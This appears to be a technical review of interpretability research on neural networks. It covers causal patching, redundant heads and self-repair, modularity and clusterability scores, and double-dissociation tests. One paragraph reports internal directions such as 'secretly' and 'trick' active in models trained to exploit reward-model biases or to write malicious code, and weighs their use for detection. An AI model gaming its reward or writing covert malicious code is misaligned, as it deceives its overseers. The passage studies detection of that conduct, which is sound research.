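Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied directions in Anthropic's Claude models that make particular words more likely. For each layer, they computed how a small change in the representation would affect the last layer at the same and later tokens, and averaged these effects over 1,000 texts. Combining this average with the model's output step gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Unlike the logit lens, this method accounts for how representations change between layers. The researchers define the "J-space" component of a representation as the part that a few of these directions can reproduce.

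The J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, but changing it often changed the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

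Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than exchanging the answer. This suggests that the model computed the answer from the concept, rather than that the "ant" direction already contained some of the answer "6".

The researchers derived directions for intermediate concepts by a different method and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder, which held most of the variance, did so in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values at their original levels. The J-space part should have some advantage, because the J-space method selects directions by their average effect on the output. Still, a measure based on variance could miss most of what matters for these answers.

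Only some tasks used these directions. In one experiment, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token over a range of layers. The model could still write fluently but did poorly on complex reasoning that it did not write out.

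The term "workspace" for the J-space comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. One test of this idea swapped one country, month, animal or number for another in several kinds of question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Success was lowest for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers differently. The method covers only concepts that match a single token.

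In an arithmetic example from the same study, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 reached the top rank one after another in the last third of Opus 4.5's network. This looks like the step-by-step use of depth that Csordás and colleagues did not find in Llama, although it is a single example from a different model.

### Effective information

Patching usually tests one chosen change, while effective information measures how much a part of a system determines what follows across all its possible states. The researcher sets the inputs at random, with every state equally likely, and computes the mutual information between inputs and outputs. Because the researcher sets the inputs, a common cause can't create a false connection between inputs and outputs, as it can in observational estimates.

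*Examining the Causal Structures of Deep Neural Networks Using Information Theory* (Marrow, Michaud and Hoel, 2020) adapts the measure to deep networks and also compares how much each input affects each output when it varies alone and when all inputs vary together. In the earlier example of a unit that is active if exactly one of its two inputs is on, an input that varies while the other stays off transmits 1 bit, so the two inputs have a total "sensitivity" of 2 bits. When both vary, neither input transmits anything alone, and the effective information of the whole is 1 bit, all of it synergistic. Marrow and colleagues call the 2 bits of lost sensitivity "degeneracy", because the connections interfere with each other. They tracked these quantities in small classifiers during training and suggest that the quantities may help to explain generalisation.

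Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013) had earlier used effective information to compare scales of description, in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. Suppose two units have four joint states. Each of the first three leads to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads to itself. Setting each state equally often gives 0.81 bits of effective information. Now suppose a researcher groups the first three states as A and calls the fourth B. A always leads to A and B to B, which gives 1 bit, so the coarser description appears to have more causal power.

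The result depends on how often the researcher sets each state. Setting A and B equally often means setting the fourth state half the time instead of a quarter. If the researcher sets the original four states with these frequencies, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. The gain comes from changing the interventions, so it doesn't prove that groups of units control a network more than the units themselves do. In a real layer, setting units to independent random values may also create combinations that no input would produce, and the estimate again depends on the range and width of the bins.

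### Redundant routes and self-repair

An ablation can miss a route if another route does the same job. Suppose two attention heads both deliver "Apple" to the last token, and a later unit needs only one of them. The model's answer stays the same if either head is removed alone, but is lost if both are removed. Checking every pair in a model with 1,000 heads would take 499,500 tests, and those tests would still miss a group of three redundant heads.

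Patching in both directions helps reveal such cases. In a run where both heads carry the wrong information, restoring either one brings back the answer, so each has an effect of 1 even though removing it alone has an effect of 0. If the later unit needs both heads, removing either one destroys the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

Curth and colleagues found a related imbalance in models they had trained on the family stories. Patching a single token could easily make the model treat a "brother" story as an "uncle" one, but patching from "uncle" to "brother" worked much less well. When the story being patched contained "uncle", later tokens had already picked up much of that information, so patching in "brother" at one token had little effect. Information about "brother" spread less, probably because adding a sibling to a chain of relations usually leaves the answer unchanged.

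Language models can also compensate after an ablation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some heads copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, backup heads did much of the copying instead, and the logit difference between the two names fell by only about 5%. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables units and so might encourage backups.

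Some of this repair requires no backup mechanism. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces part of it to the final normalisation. If removing a head makes the residual stream 10% shorter, normalisation enlarges all remaining contributions by about 11%. This can offset up to 30% of the head's direct effect on the output. Rushing and Nanda also found that repair is usually incomplete and varies greatly from prompt to prompt. A small effect after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a pathway normally does little.

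### Activations that the network never produces

Replacing part of an activation can create a combination of values that no input would produce. Suppose a layer's natural representations fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), three common kinds of intervention all moved representations further from their natural distribution than ordinary sampling differences would.

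This can be harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which an intervention gives the expected result through a mechanism the network doesn't use for natural inputs. The network sums the outputs of three ReLU units, and a positive total means class A. The researchers add the average difference between A and B to a class B representation, which is a common way to test whether a direction encodes a class. For one of the two class B inputs, the total rises from 0 to 0.5, as the hypothesis predicts, but the entire increase comes from the third unit, which is never active for natural inputs.

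An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same change produces class A when a context value is low but class C when the value is 0.9, although a value of 0.9 would not produce class C without the change. A researcher who tested only low values would miss this effect.

Moving the altered activation to the nearest point between natural class A examples silences the third unit, and the total returns to zero. This solution is incomplete because the new point is the average of the two natural A inputs, and the network doesn't classify that average as A either. Grant and colleagues instead added a training penalty that keeps altered representations close to natural ones with the same properties. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance without making the intervention less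 accurate. However, they have no reliable way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. The same concern applies to removing whole layers and to the double-strength exchanges in the J-space study.

### Flow measures as signs of failure

None of these studies validated a measure of flow as a health indicator by tracking it in healthy and failing networks and counting missed failures and false alarms. The nearest candidate is the gradient on the query and key weights, which almost vanished in Hofmann and Mäder's collapsed transformers. But this gradient measures how the training signal passes backwards, not how information about an input passes forwards, and Hofmann and Mäder tested it only on damage they caused deliberately.

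Models can use more of their layers and still perform worse. Curth and colleagues retrained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the family stories, changing all the weights in some models and only the attention weights in others. The fully retrained models used more of their layers to combine information, but they lost their general ability to model language and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The models with only their attention weights changed kept that ability and handled the longer stories without losing accuracy.

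Gurnee and colleagues report more promising results for unwanted behaviour. The J-space directions for "reward" and "bias" were active in a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and those for "secretly" and "trick" were active in a model trained to write malicious code. These words could help an investigator decide what to examine next. To use them to detect such training, a developer would need to know how often they appear in models without it, and whether someone who didn't know a model's history could use them to tell which kind of model it was.

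## How is the separation of pathways measured from the weights?

Information can pass directly from one unit to another only if the weight between them is not zero. Researchers can therefore look for separate pathways in the weights without running the network on any input. This takes less work than patching or ablation, but it doesn't show which of the possible routes the network relies on.

### Isolation, the normalised cut and modularity

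Researchers treat the network as a graph in which each unit is a node and each weight is an edge. The strength of an edge is the weight's absolute value, because a weight of −1 lets one unit affect another as much as a weight of 1 does. Researchers then divide the nodes into modules and compare the edge strength within modules with the edge strength between them.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. The first input feeds the first hidden unit, which feeds the first output, each with a weight of 4. The second input, hidden unit and output form an identical chain. Each input also feeds the other chain's hidden unit, one with a weight of 1 and the other with −1. If each chain is a module, the absolute weights sum to 8 within each module and 2 between them.

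*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) defines a module's isolation as the weight inside it divided by the sum of that weight and the weight connecting it to other modules. In the example this is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.80. The network's isolation is the average over its modules.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, divides the weight leaving each module by the combined strength of the module's units, then adds up the results for all modules. A unit's strength is the total weight of its edges. Each internal edge counts twice, once at each end, so a chain's combined strength is 8 + 8 + 2 = 18, and the n-cut is 2/18 + 2/18 = 0.22. A lower value means more separation. Dividing the n-cut by the number of modules gives the average share of a module's strength that comes from edges leading outside, which is 11% in the example.

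Modularity, written Q, comes from work by Michelle Girvan and Mark Newman on social and biological networks. As Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) explain in *Clustering units in neural networks*, it compares the connections inside modules with what chance would produce. The formula is

Q = Σ [w/m − (s/2m)²],

where the sum runs over the modules, w is the weight inside a module, s is the combined strength of its units and m is the total weight in the network. In the example, 16 of the total weight of 18 lies inside modules, or 88.9%. Now imagine cutting every edge in half and joining the halves at random. Each module has half of all the edge ends, so half of the weight would fall inside modules by chance. Q is therefore 0.889 − 0.5, or about 0.39.

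### What chance would produce

Isolation does not correct for chance, so the interpretation of a value depends on the number of modules. If all the weights are equal and each of k modules contains the same share of every layer, isolation is 1/(2k − 1), which is 0.33 for two modules and 0.05 for ten. A value of 0.33 can therefore mean no separation if there are two modules, or a good deal of it if there are ten.

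The chance term in Q applies to modules chosen in advance. In practice, researchers search for the division with the highest Q, which finds some apparent structure even in a random graph. In *Structure Before Sampling* (2026), graphs of speech recordings had a Q of 0.470 for Bangla and 0.404 for English, but random graphs in which every node kept its number of links still had a Q of 0.172 and 0.177.

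The chance term in Q also does not account for layers. Suppose a network has four layers of equal size, and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer with the same weight. This network has no separate pathways, and dividing each layer into a left and a right half gives a Q of zero. But putting the first two layers in one module and the last two in another leaves two thirds of the weight inside modules, compared with one half expected by chance, so Q is 0.17. A search for the highest Q will therefore tend to split a network into groups of adjacent layers. Soligo and colleagues found this problem with the Louvain algorithm, a fast and widely used method of searching for high Q. The modules it produced spanned too few layers.

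Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, estimated chance by shuffling the weights:

1. Find modules in the trained network with a clustering algorithm and compute the n-cut.
2. Move the weights within each layer to random positions, so that the layer keeps the same set of numbers.
3. Run the clustering algorithm on the shuffled network and compute its n-cut.
4. Repeat this many times and count how many shuffled networks have a lower n-cut than the trained one.

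If training had arranged the weights no differently from chance, the trained network would beat all 320 shuffled copies only about once in 321 cases. Because shuffling keeps the layers, cutting across the depth gives the trained network no advantage over these copies. But shuffling evens out the strengths of the units, whereas Q's chance term preserves them. If a few units hold most of a layer's weight, that alone can make the trained network differ from its shuffled copies.

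Comparing a network with its shuffled copies can reverse a conclusion based on n-cut alone. Filan and colleagues trained ten small networks with an added loss term that rewarded separation. Their average n-cut was 8.93, compared with 10.02 in ordinary networks, but the n-cut of their shuffled copies fell further, from 10.04 to 8.14. The term had changed the sizes of the weights in a way that made any arrangement of them easier to divide. After the researchers removed most of the small networks' weights, seven of the ten had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

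### Early results on image networks

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 study later replaced, reported the first results. The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 units on small images of digits (MNIST) and clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. They then pruned 90% of the weights, divided each network into four modules and compared it with 320 shuffled versions of itself.

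| Images | Dropout in training | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

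Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than every shuffled version of themselves. Dropout made networks more separated on all three image datasets, although one might expect the opposite because it encourages units to draw on many others.

The differences were reliable but small. In the Fashion-MNIST networks trained without dropout, about 47% of a module's strength came from edges leading outside the module, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as still rather monolithic.

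Filan and colleagues also tested whether weight updates alone produce the effect. They trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn, and none was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffles. When they used only 3,000 noise images and no dropout, the networks memorised the labels and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. These networks were about as clusterable as networks that had learned to recognise digits. Clusterability seems to accompany learning, but it can't distinguish useful learning from memorisation, which a health indicator would need to do.

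Two further experiments tested whether the n-cut responds to tasks with separable parts. In one, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it could process the two halves separately before combining them. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, well below the 9.18 for their shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the gap was much smaller (8.92 and 9.04). In the other experiment, the researchers trained networks on a mix of digits and pictures of vertical lines. The n-cut of these networks was between those of networks trained on either kind of picture alone. The researchers had expected it to be lower than both, because they thought the networks would develop a part for each kind.

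The 2021 study also covered six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. When divided into twelve modules, each network was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffles averaged 4.185, so the average share of a module's connection strength that led outside the module differed by only half a percentage point. The difference was statistically clear because the shuffles varied so little. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffles averaged 2.94, so almost all of its apparent separation came from its architecture and the sizes of its weights.

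Smaller convolutional networks gave mixed results. Some trained on CIFAR-10 without pruning or any regulariser had an n-cut of 8.19, while their shuffles averaged 3.82. This is probably because training had concentrated the large weights on a few units, and shuffling scattered those weights into small groups that are easy to cut apart. In other networks, the clustering algorithm sometimes found small groups of units with almost no connection to the rest, which brought the n-cut close to zero. Filan and colleagues retrained those networks because the near-zero value did not reflect how well the bulk of the network could be divided.

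### The same function with a different score

The main flaw in all three scores is that they can change when the network's function does not. Suppose a module contains an input and a ReLU unit, joined by a weight of 1, and another weight of 1 connects the ReLU unit to a unit outside the module. The module's isolation is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.50. Multiplying the inside weight by 10 and dividing the outside weight by 10 leaves the function the same, as with the rescaling that changes a layer's eigenvalues, but raises isolation to 10/(10 + 0.1), or 0.99. The reverse lowers it to 0.01.

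Multiplying every weight in the graph by the same number doesn't change the scores, because they are all ratios. But multiplying one unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number can change them. Shuffling doesn't solve this problem, because the shuffled copies are made from the rescaled weights.

Filan and colleagues recognised that a loss term rewarding separation would encourage such rescaling. After each training step with that term, they therefore rescaled every hidden unit so that its incoming weights and bias had a combined length of √2, and adjusted its outgoing weights to preserve the function. Both versions of the example then have an inside weight of 1.41, an outside weight of 0.71 and an isolation of 0.67. This normalisation gives equivalent networks the same score, but not the only correct one, because the score depends on the chosen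 length. A length of 1 would give an isolation of 0.50.

They did not describe this step for ordinary fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, they corrected for batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's output and so makes the raw size of its incoming weights misleading.

*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) scales each unit's incoming weights to length 1 before looking for clusters. This alone removes only half of the problem, because dividing a unit's outgoing weights by 10 still changes its share of the inputs to each unit in the next layer, and scaling all of those inputs together doesn't restore that share.

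### Training networks to have isolated modules

Soligo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train small networks to move through grids, for example to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. To encourage separate modules, they extended a method from *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) that gives every unit a position in space and penalises long connections more than short ones. Soligo and colleagues' penalty on a weight w over a distance d is roughly log(1 + d|w|). At a distance of 1, the penalty is 1.10 for one weight of 2 and 1.39 for two weights of 1, so the network tends to keep a few strong connections and lose the weak ones. During training, the method also swaps the positions of strongly connected units to shorten their connections.

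Isolation rose as the penalty grew stronger. In the two obstacle tasks, the modules eventually separated completely, but performance fell somewhat. In a third task, where the network had to reach one of two keys, both modules kept using the input that identified the right key because each needed it. A lower isolation score there reflected the task rather than a fault.

In a ReLU network, a penalty on distance can also raise isolation without separating anything. Suppose the outside connection in the earlier example is four times as long as the inside one, and both weights are 1. Of the rescalings that leave the function unchanged, the one with the lowest total penalty doubles the inside weight and halves the outside weight, which raises isolation from 0.50 to 0.80. But rescaling can't explain complete separation, because it can't turn a nonzero weight into zero.

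### Measuring separation in transformers

A graph of individual weights fits a transformer poorly, because its attention heads affect each other only through the residual stream. Richard Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, therefore measured how well the directions that one component writes line up with the directions that another reads. The coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖),

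where W is the matrix that writes to the stream, R is the matrix that reads from it, and the bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For two single neurons, this is the absolute cosine between two directions. If one neuron writes along (3, 4) and a later one reads along (4, 3), C is 24/25, or 0.96. If the later one reads along (4, −3), C is zero.

Dividing by both sizes removes the effect of moving scale from a neuron's incoming weights to its outgoing ones. It also discards real differences in strength, so a head that wrote to the stream a thousand times more weakly would have the same C, although it would influence later layers much less.

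If the two sets of directions are oriented at random, the average of C² is exactly 1 divided by the width of the stream. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, so a typical C by chance is about 0.04. In the seven language models that Wang mapped, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with about 5% in untrained models. Many pairs were below chance, meaning their directions overlapped less than random ones would. This was most common on the route by which one head's output affects what a later head copies, where 65% of pairs in GPT-2 small were below chance and 25% were above it.

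In two Pythia models saved at several stages of training, strong coupling appeared within the first thousand steps. Pairs with coupling below chance first appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and their number grew until the end of training. Weak coupling in these models is therefore learned, not left over from their random starting weights.

About 47% of GPT-2's possible connections between attention heads were significantly above chance, so Wang needed a stricter standard to find modules. He compared each connection with others of the same kind across the same number of layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512. The Louvain algorithm then divided the heads into five groups, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. One group of 30 heads contained all five heads known to copy earlier text from the prompt, and disabling the group removed nearly all of the model's ability to do this.

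*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduces a new type of language model and reports that a graph with positive modularity (Q) appears in the model's weight matrices during training. Positive Q alone is weak evidence of separate pathways, because searches for partitions with high Q also find positive values in random graphs.

### The number of modules and the choice of algorithm

Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, which requires the researcher to choose the number of modules. With 4, 7 or 10 modules, most of their pruned MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffles. None of the 40 networks did with two modules, possibly because the algorithm divided them into early and late layers. Shuffling within layers doesn't change the total weight between layers, so a trained network and its shuffles would then have the same n-cut.

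Watanabe (2018), in *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, points out that the right number of modules is not known in advance, and proposes a tree that shows groups at every level of detail. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* instead uses the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix computed from the edges. Each completely separate part of a graph contributes one eigenvalue of zero, and weak links between parts raise some of these slightly. For the six-unit example at the start of this section, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.20, 1, 1, 1.80 and 2. Two are close to zero and the next is 1, a gap that correctly suggests two modules. There may be no clear gap in a network whose modules are less distinct.

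The Louvain algorithm determines the number of modules, but its results also depend on how it is applied. Soligo and colleagues left the input units out of the initial search and then merged neighbouring modules. They chose the mergers that most increased the sum of two scores, isolation and agreement with groups of units whose activations rose and fell together. Merging raised average isolation by 16.8%. An increase was to be expected, because isolation was part of what they maximised and merging two modules turns the weight between them into internal weight. Merging all the modules into one would give a perfect isolation score, so they define the isolation of an undivided network as zero.

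Groups based on weights also need not match groups based on what units do. Lange and colleagues found little agreement even between two ways of grouping units by function, one based on how the units respond to inputs and the other on how they affect the output. Activity can also separate before the weights do. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) found this in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, where they trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, to keep the information in two groups of units separate. A monitor that used only the weights would have detected the change late.

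All the graphs above also depend on the choice of nodes. If pathways run along directions that combine many units, a graph of single units can show dense connections even though the pathways are separate. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines this possibility by rotating the axes of the representations and looking for modules among the new directions.

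## Do separated pathways carry separate functions?

Two pathways can have separate weights and still serve the same functions. Suppose a network decides whether a photograph shows an animal and whether it shows an outdoor scene. One chain of units processes the left half of the picture and another the right half, and they meet only at the output, where the network combines evidence from both to make each decision. The chains would get a high score on a weight-based measure of separation, but damage to either would harm both decisions. Lange and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Béna and Goodman in which modules did not always have separate functions, even when the connections between them were very sparse.

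Two functions can also be separate when they share units, because they can use different weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) compare units to wires for this reason in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*. Researchers therefore have to intervene on a network to find out what a pathway does. Soligo and colleagues, for example, changed weights in their grid-navigation networks to check that different modules controlled movement along different axes.

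### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they study brain damage. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) cites a 2005 study of patients who had severe problems with grammar but could still do arithmetic. This suggests that the two abilities use different parts of the brain, but arithmetic might just withstand damage better. Patients with the reverse pattern would rule out that explanation. Together, the two patterns form a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs only function A and damage to part B impairs only function B.

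Saha, Bergen and Khosla turn this idea into an index in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*:

DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0).

S₁ and S₂, the intended effects, are the falls in accuracy on each function when the researcher ablates the part assigned to it. C₁ and C₂, the collateral effects, are the falls when the researcher ablates the other part. The index compares the weaker intended effect with the worse collateral effect, so a selective ablation of one part can't make up for an unselective ablation of the other. The index reaches 1 only if accuracy can fall from 100% to zero. On a yes-or-no task, guessing is right half the time, so the index normally can't exceed 0.5.

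### Learned masks

Csordás and colleagues looked for pathways by searching for the weights each function needs. They froze the weights of a trained network, then trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight. The mask had to preserve one function while keeping as few weights as possible. It could not rescale weights, since that might have created a new function instead of revealing an existing one. Inverting the mask removes the weights it kept, which tests whether the function depends on them.

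In one experiment, networks computed two sums, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each. The networks shared few weights between the sums, although they could have used the same weights for both because the operation is the same. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on it from 100% to 2% and left the second sum at 100%. Removing the weights for the second sum cut accuracy on it to 2% and left the first at 99%. These averages give an index of 0.97 (0.98 − 0.01). The feedforward networks reached 0.71.

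This is an almost perfect double dissociation between two pathways that perform the same operation. A high index therefore shows that a researcher can damage one ability without damaging the other, but not that the pathways perform different operations.

In another experiment, networks added or multiplied numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between them. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are.

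Multiplication also used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which complicates measuring their overlap. The usual measure divides the number of shared weights by the number that at least one of the functions uses. Even if multiplication used all of addition's weights, the result would be only 1/3.8, or 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the number in the smaller set, which would give 1 in that case.

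### The choice of axes

A layer's functions can seem inseparable when a researcher ablates single units, even if they separate completely along other axes. Suppose function A decides whether the sum of two units' activations is positive, and function B decides whether the first minus the second is positive. For the activations (3, 1), the sum is 4 and the difference is 2, so both answers are yes. Setting the first unit to zero leaves (0, 1), which changes the difference to −1, so B gives the wrong answer. For (3, −1), the same ablation changes the sum from 2 to −1, so A gives the wrong answer. If the points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, ablating either unit lowers the accuracy of both functions from 100% to 75%. The intended and collateral effects are then equal, so the index is zero.

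Rotating the axes by 45 degrees makes one new coordinate the sum and the other the difference, each divided by √2. The point (3, 1) becomes (2.83, 1.41). Setting the first new coordinate to zero and rotating back gives (1, −1), which has a sum of 0 and a difference of 2. Function A then performs at chance, while B remains perfectly accurate. Setting the second new coordinate to zero instead gives (2, 2), which preserves the sum and removes the difference. The index is 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no task.

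A rotation can't fully separate functions whose directions aren't perpendicular. For example, if A reads the sum of two units and B reads only the first unit, their directions are 45 degrees apart. But a researcher can still separate them by using the sum and the first activation as coordinates, which for (3, 1) are 4 and 3. Setting the sum to zero while keeping the first activation gives (3, −3), which destroys A's function but not B's. Setting the first activation to zero while keeping the sum gives (0, 4), which destroys B's function but not A's.

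Saha and colleagues define three notions of modularity that correspond to these cases. Unit-level modularity requires separate groups of units, orthogonal modularity allows any rotation before the separation into groups, and linear modularity allows any reversible linear map whose condition number is within a set limit. Each notion includes the one before it. The condition number is the ratio between the map's greatest and smallest stretch, and is 1 for a rotation. With axes of equal length, separating directions 45 degrees apart requires a condition number of about 2.4, and separating directions one degree apart requires about 115.

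### Recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested these notions by intervention in recurrent networks with 256 units. They used a map Q to turn the activations into new coordinates, and divided these into a block for function A, a block for function B and a residual for everything else. The procedure was:

1. Record the activations of a trained network on both tasks.
2. Train Q together with two linear readouts. One predicts the correct output for task A from block A alone, and the other does the same for task B.
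3. Run the network on new trials. At every time step, apply Q, set one block to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue.
4. Measure accuracy on both tasks, using 500 held-out trials for each.

The training loss depends on how well each block predicts its own task's output, not on what happens after an ablation.

Saha and colleagues studied networks that had learned 11 tasks modelled on laboratory tests of cognition. They first compared two tasks that share no computation, pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. In networks with softplus units (a smooth version of ReLU), 74% of units varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. In networks with tanh units, only 30% did. Earlier researchers had concluded that tanh networks lacked modules.

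Another ten tanh networks received noisy information about motion and colour, together with a signal telling them which of the two to judge.

| Networks and tasks | Units | Rotated subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, the same two tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

The softplus networks separated the tasks at every level. In the tanh networks, choosing units by how much they varied in each task gave an index of zero, and searching for a better choice of units raised it only to 0.08. When Saha and colleagues allowed a rotation, the index rose to 0.47. In these tasks, a response counts as correct within 36 degrees of the target, so pointing at random succeeds 20% of the time and the index can hardly exceed 0.8. The tanh networks' separation is therefore substantial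 but far from complete.

The index has an even lower maximum for motion and colour, about 0.37, because the intact networks were right 87% of the time on a two-way choice. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy to 51% on motion and 84% on colour. Ablating the colour subspace lowered it to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. Ablating the residual lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, so each task also depended on activity outside its own subspace.

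The same networks show that a readable direction is a poor guide to what to ablate. One direction accounted for 77% of the variance in motion signal strength, and another for 76% of the variance in colour signal strength. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Can the search find separation too easily?

If two linear classifiers each read one direction of a layer, a general linear map can always separate the two directions unless they coincide. In a single layer, a high index at the linear level would therefore show little more than that the two readouts differ. The test is harder for the recurrent networks because the ablation happens at every time step, so a task that relied on the other's block at any stage could lose accuracy later.

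Saha and colleagues ran three controls on these networks:

- They searched for a separation between tasks that share most of their computation, such as choosing the stronger of two stimuli with and without a delay between them. Even with the best settings, the index was no higher than 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks.
- In each motion-and-colour network, they replaced the learned map with 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts. The average index was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps.
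- They repeated the search five times per network with the targets shuffled, which gave an average of 0.010.

The random maps and shuffled targets are weak controls because the random maps were not optimised for anything and the shuffled targets contain nothing to learn. They rule out the possibility that any sufficiently distorting map would produce the same result, but not the possibility that a well-directed search exaggerates the separation. The shared tasks are a better control because the search had real targets and still failed, but they cover only two pairs of tasks.

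Saha and colleagues also chose their results in a way that favours high values. They tested each map every 100 rounds of training and kept the version with the largest intended drops in accuracy, so ablation influenced the selection even though it was not part of the loss. The linear values of 0.70 and 0.47 also match the highest values across the subspace sizes and condition-number limits they tried. Picking the best of many settings can inflate the result even on held-out trials, so a fair test needs a further set of trials that is not used until every choice is final.

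A fair null comparison would apply the same search, with the same freedom to choose checkpoints and settings, to cases where training cannot have created separate pathways. One candidate is a recurrent network with random internal weights, in which only the output weights learn the two tasks. If the search reached 0.4 there, little of an index of 0.47 after full training would be due to what the network had learned. A second candidate is a single task split arbitrarily, for example into stimuli on the left and right. If the search separated these halves as well as it separated unrelated tasks, the index would reflect differences between inputs rather than between functions. The two identical sums show that this is a realistic concern.

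### Retrieval in vision and language models

For large pretrained models, Saha and colleagues' experiments measure retrieval rather than the effects of ablation, although their abstract refers to ablation in vision and language models too. They trained a map to place images with the same content close together in one subspace and images with the same artistic style close together in another. They then took 10,000 new images, made by rendering 100 scenes in 100 styles, and looked at each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace.

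In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, assigning whole units to either a style or a content subspace barely separated style from content. Neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style only 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace. This ratio rose to 7.2 with a rotation and 16.1 with a general linear map. The corresponding ratios for content were 1.02, 2.6 and 5.3. ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, were the main exception, with weak style retrieval in every subspace.

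Language models gave a similar result for grammar and meaning. When units in GPT-2 XL were assigned to grammar and meaning subspaces, the grammar subspace was no better than the meaning subspace for finding a sentence with the same structure. When a general linear map defined the subspaces instead, searches using the meaning subspace found the matching structure only about 5% as often as searches using the grammar subspace.

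With shuffled labels, the image ratios stayed close to 1. The method also correctly failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, because the content determines the category. These controls support the claim that the model's representations contain the distinction between content and style, although some of the learned maps had condition numbers of around 10,000. The controls don't show that the model uses the two separately, since nobody removed either subspace and measured what the model could still do. Saha and colleagues propose such a test as a next step.

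### Lesions and circuits in language models

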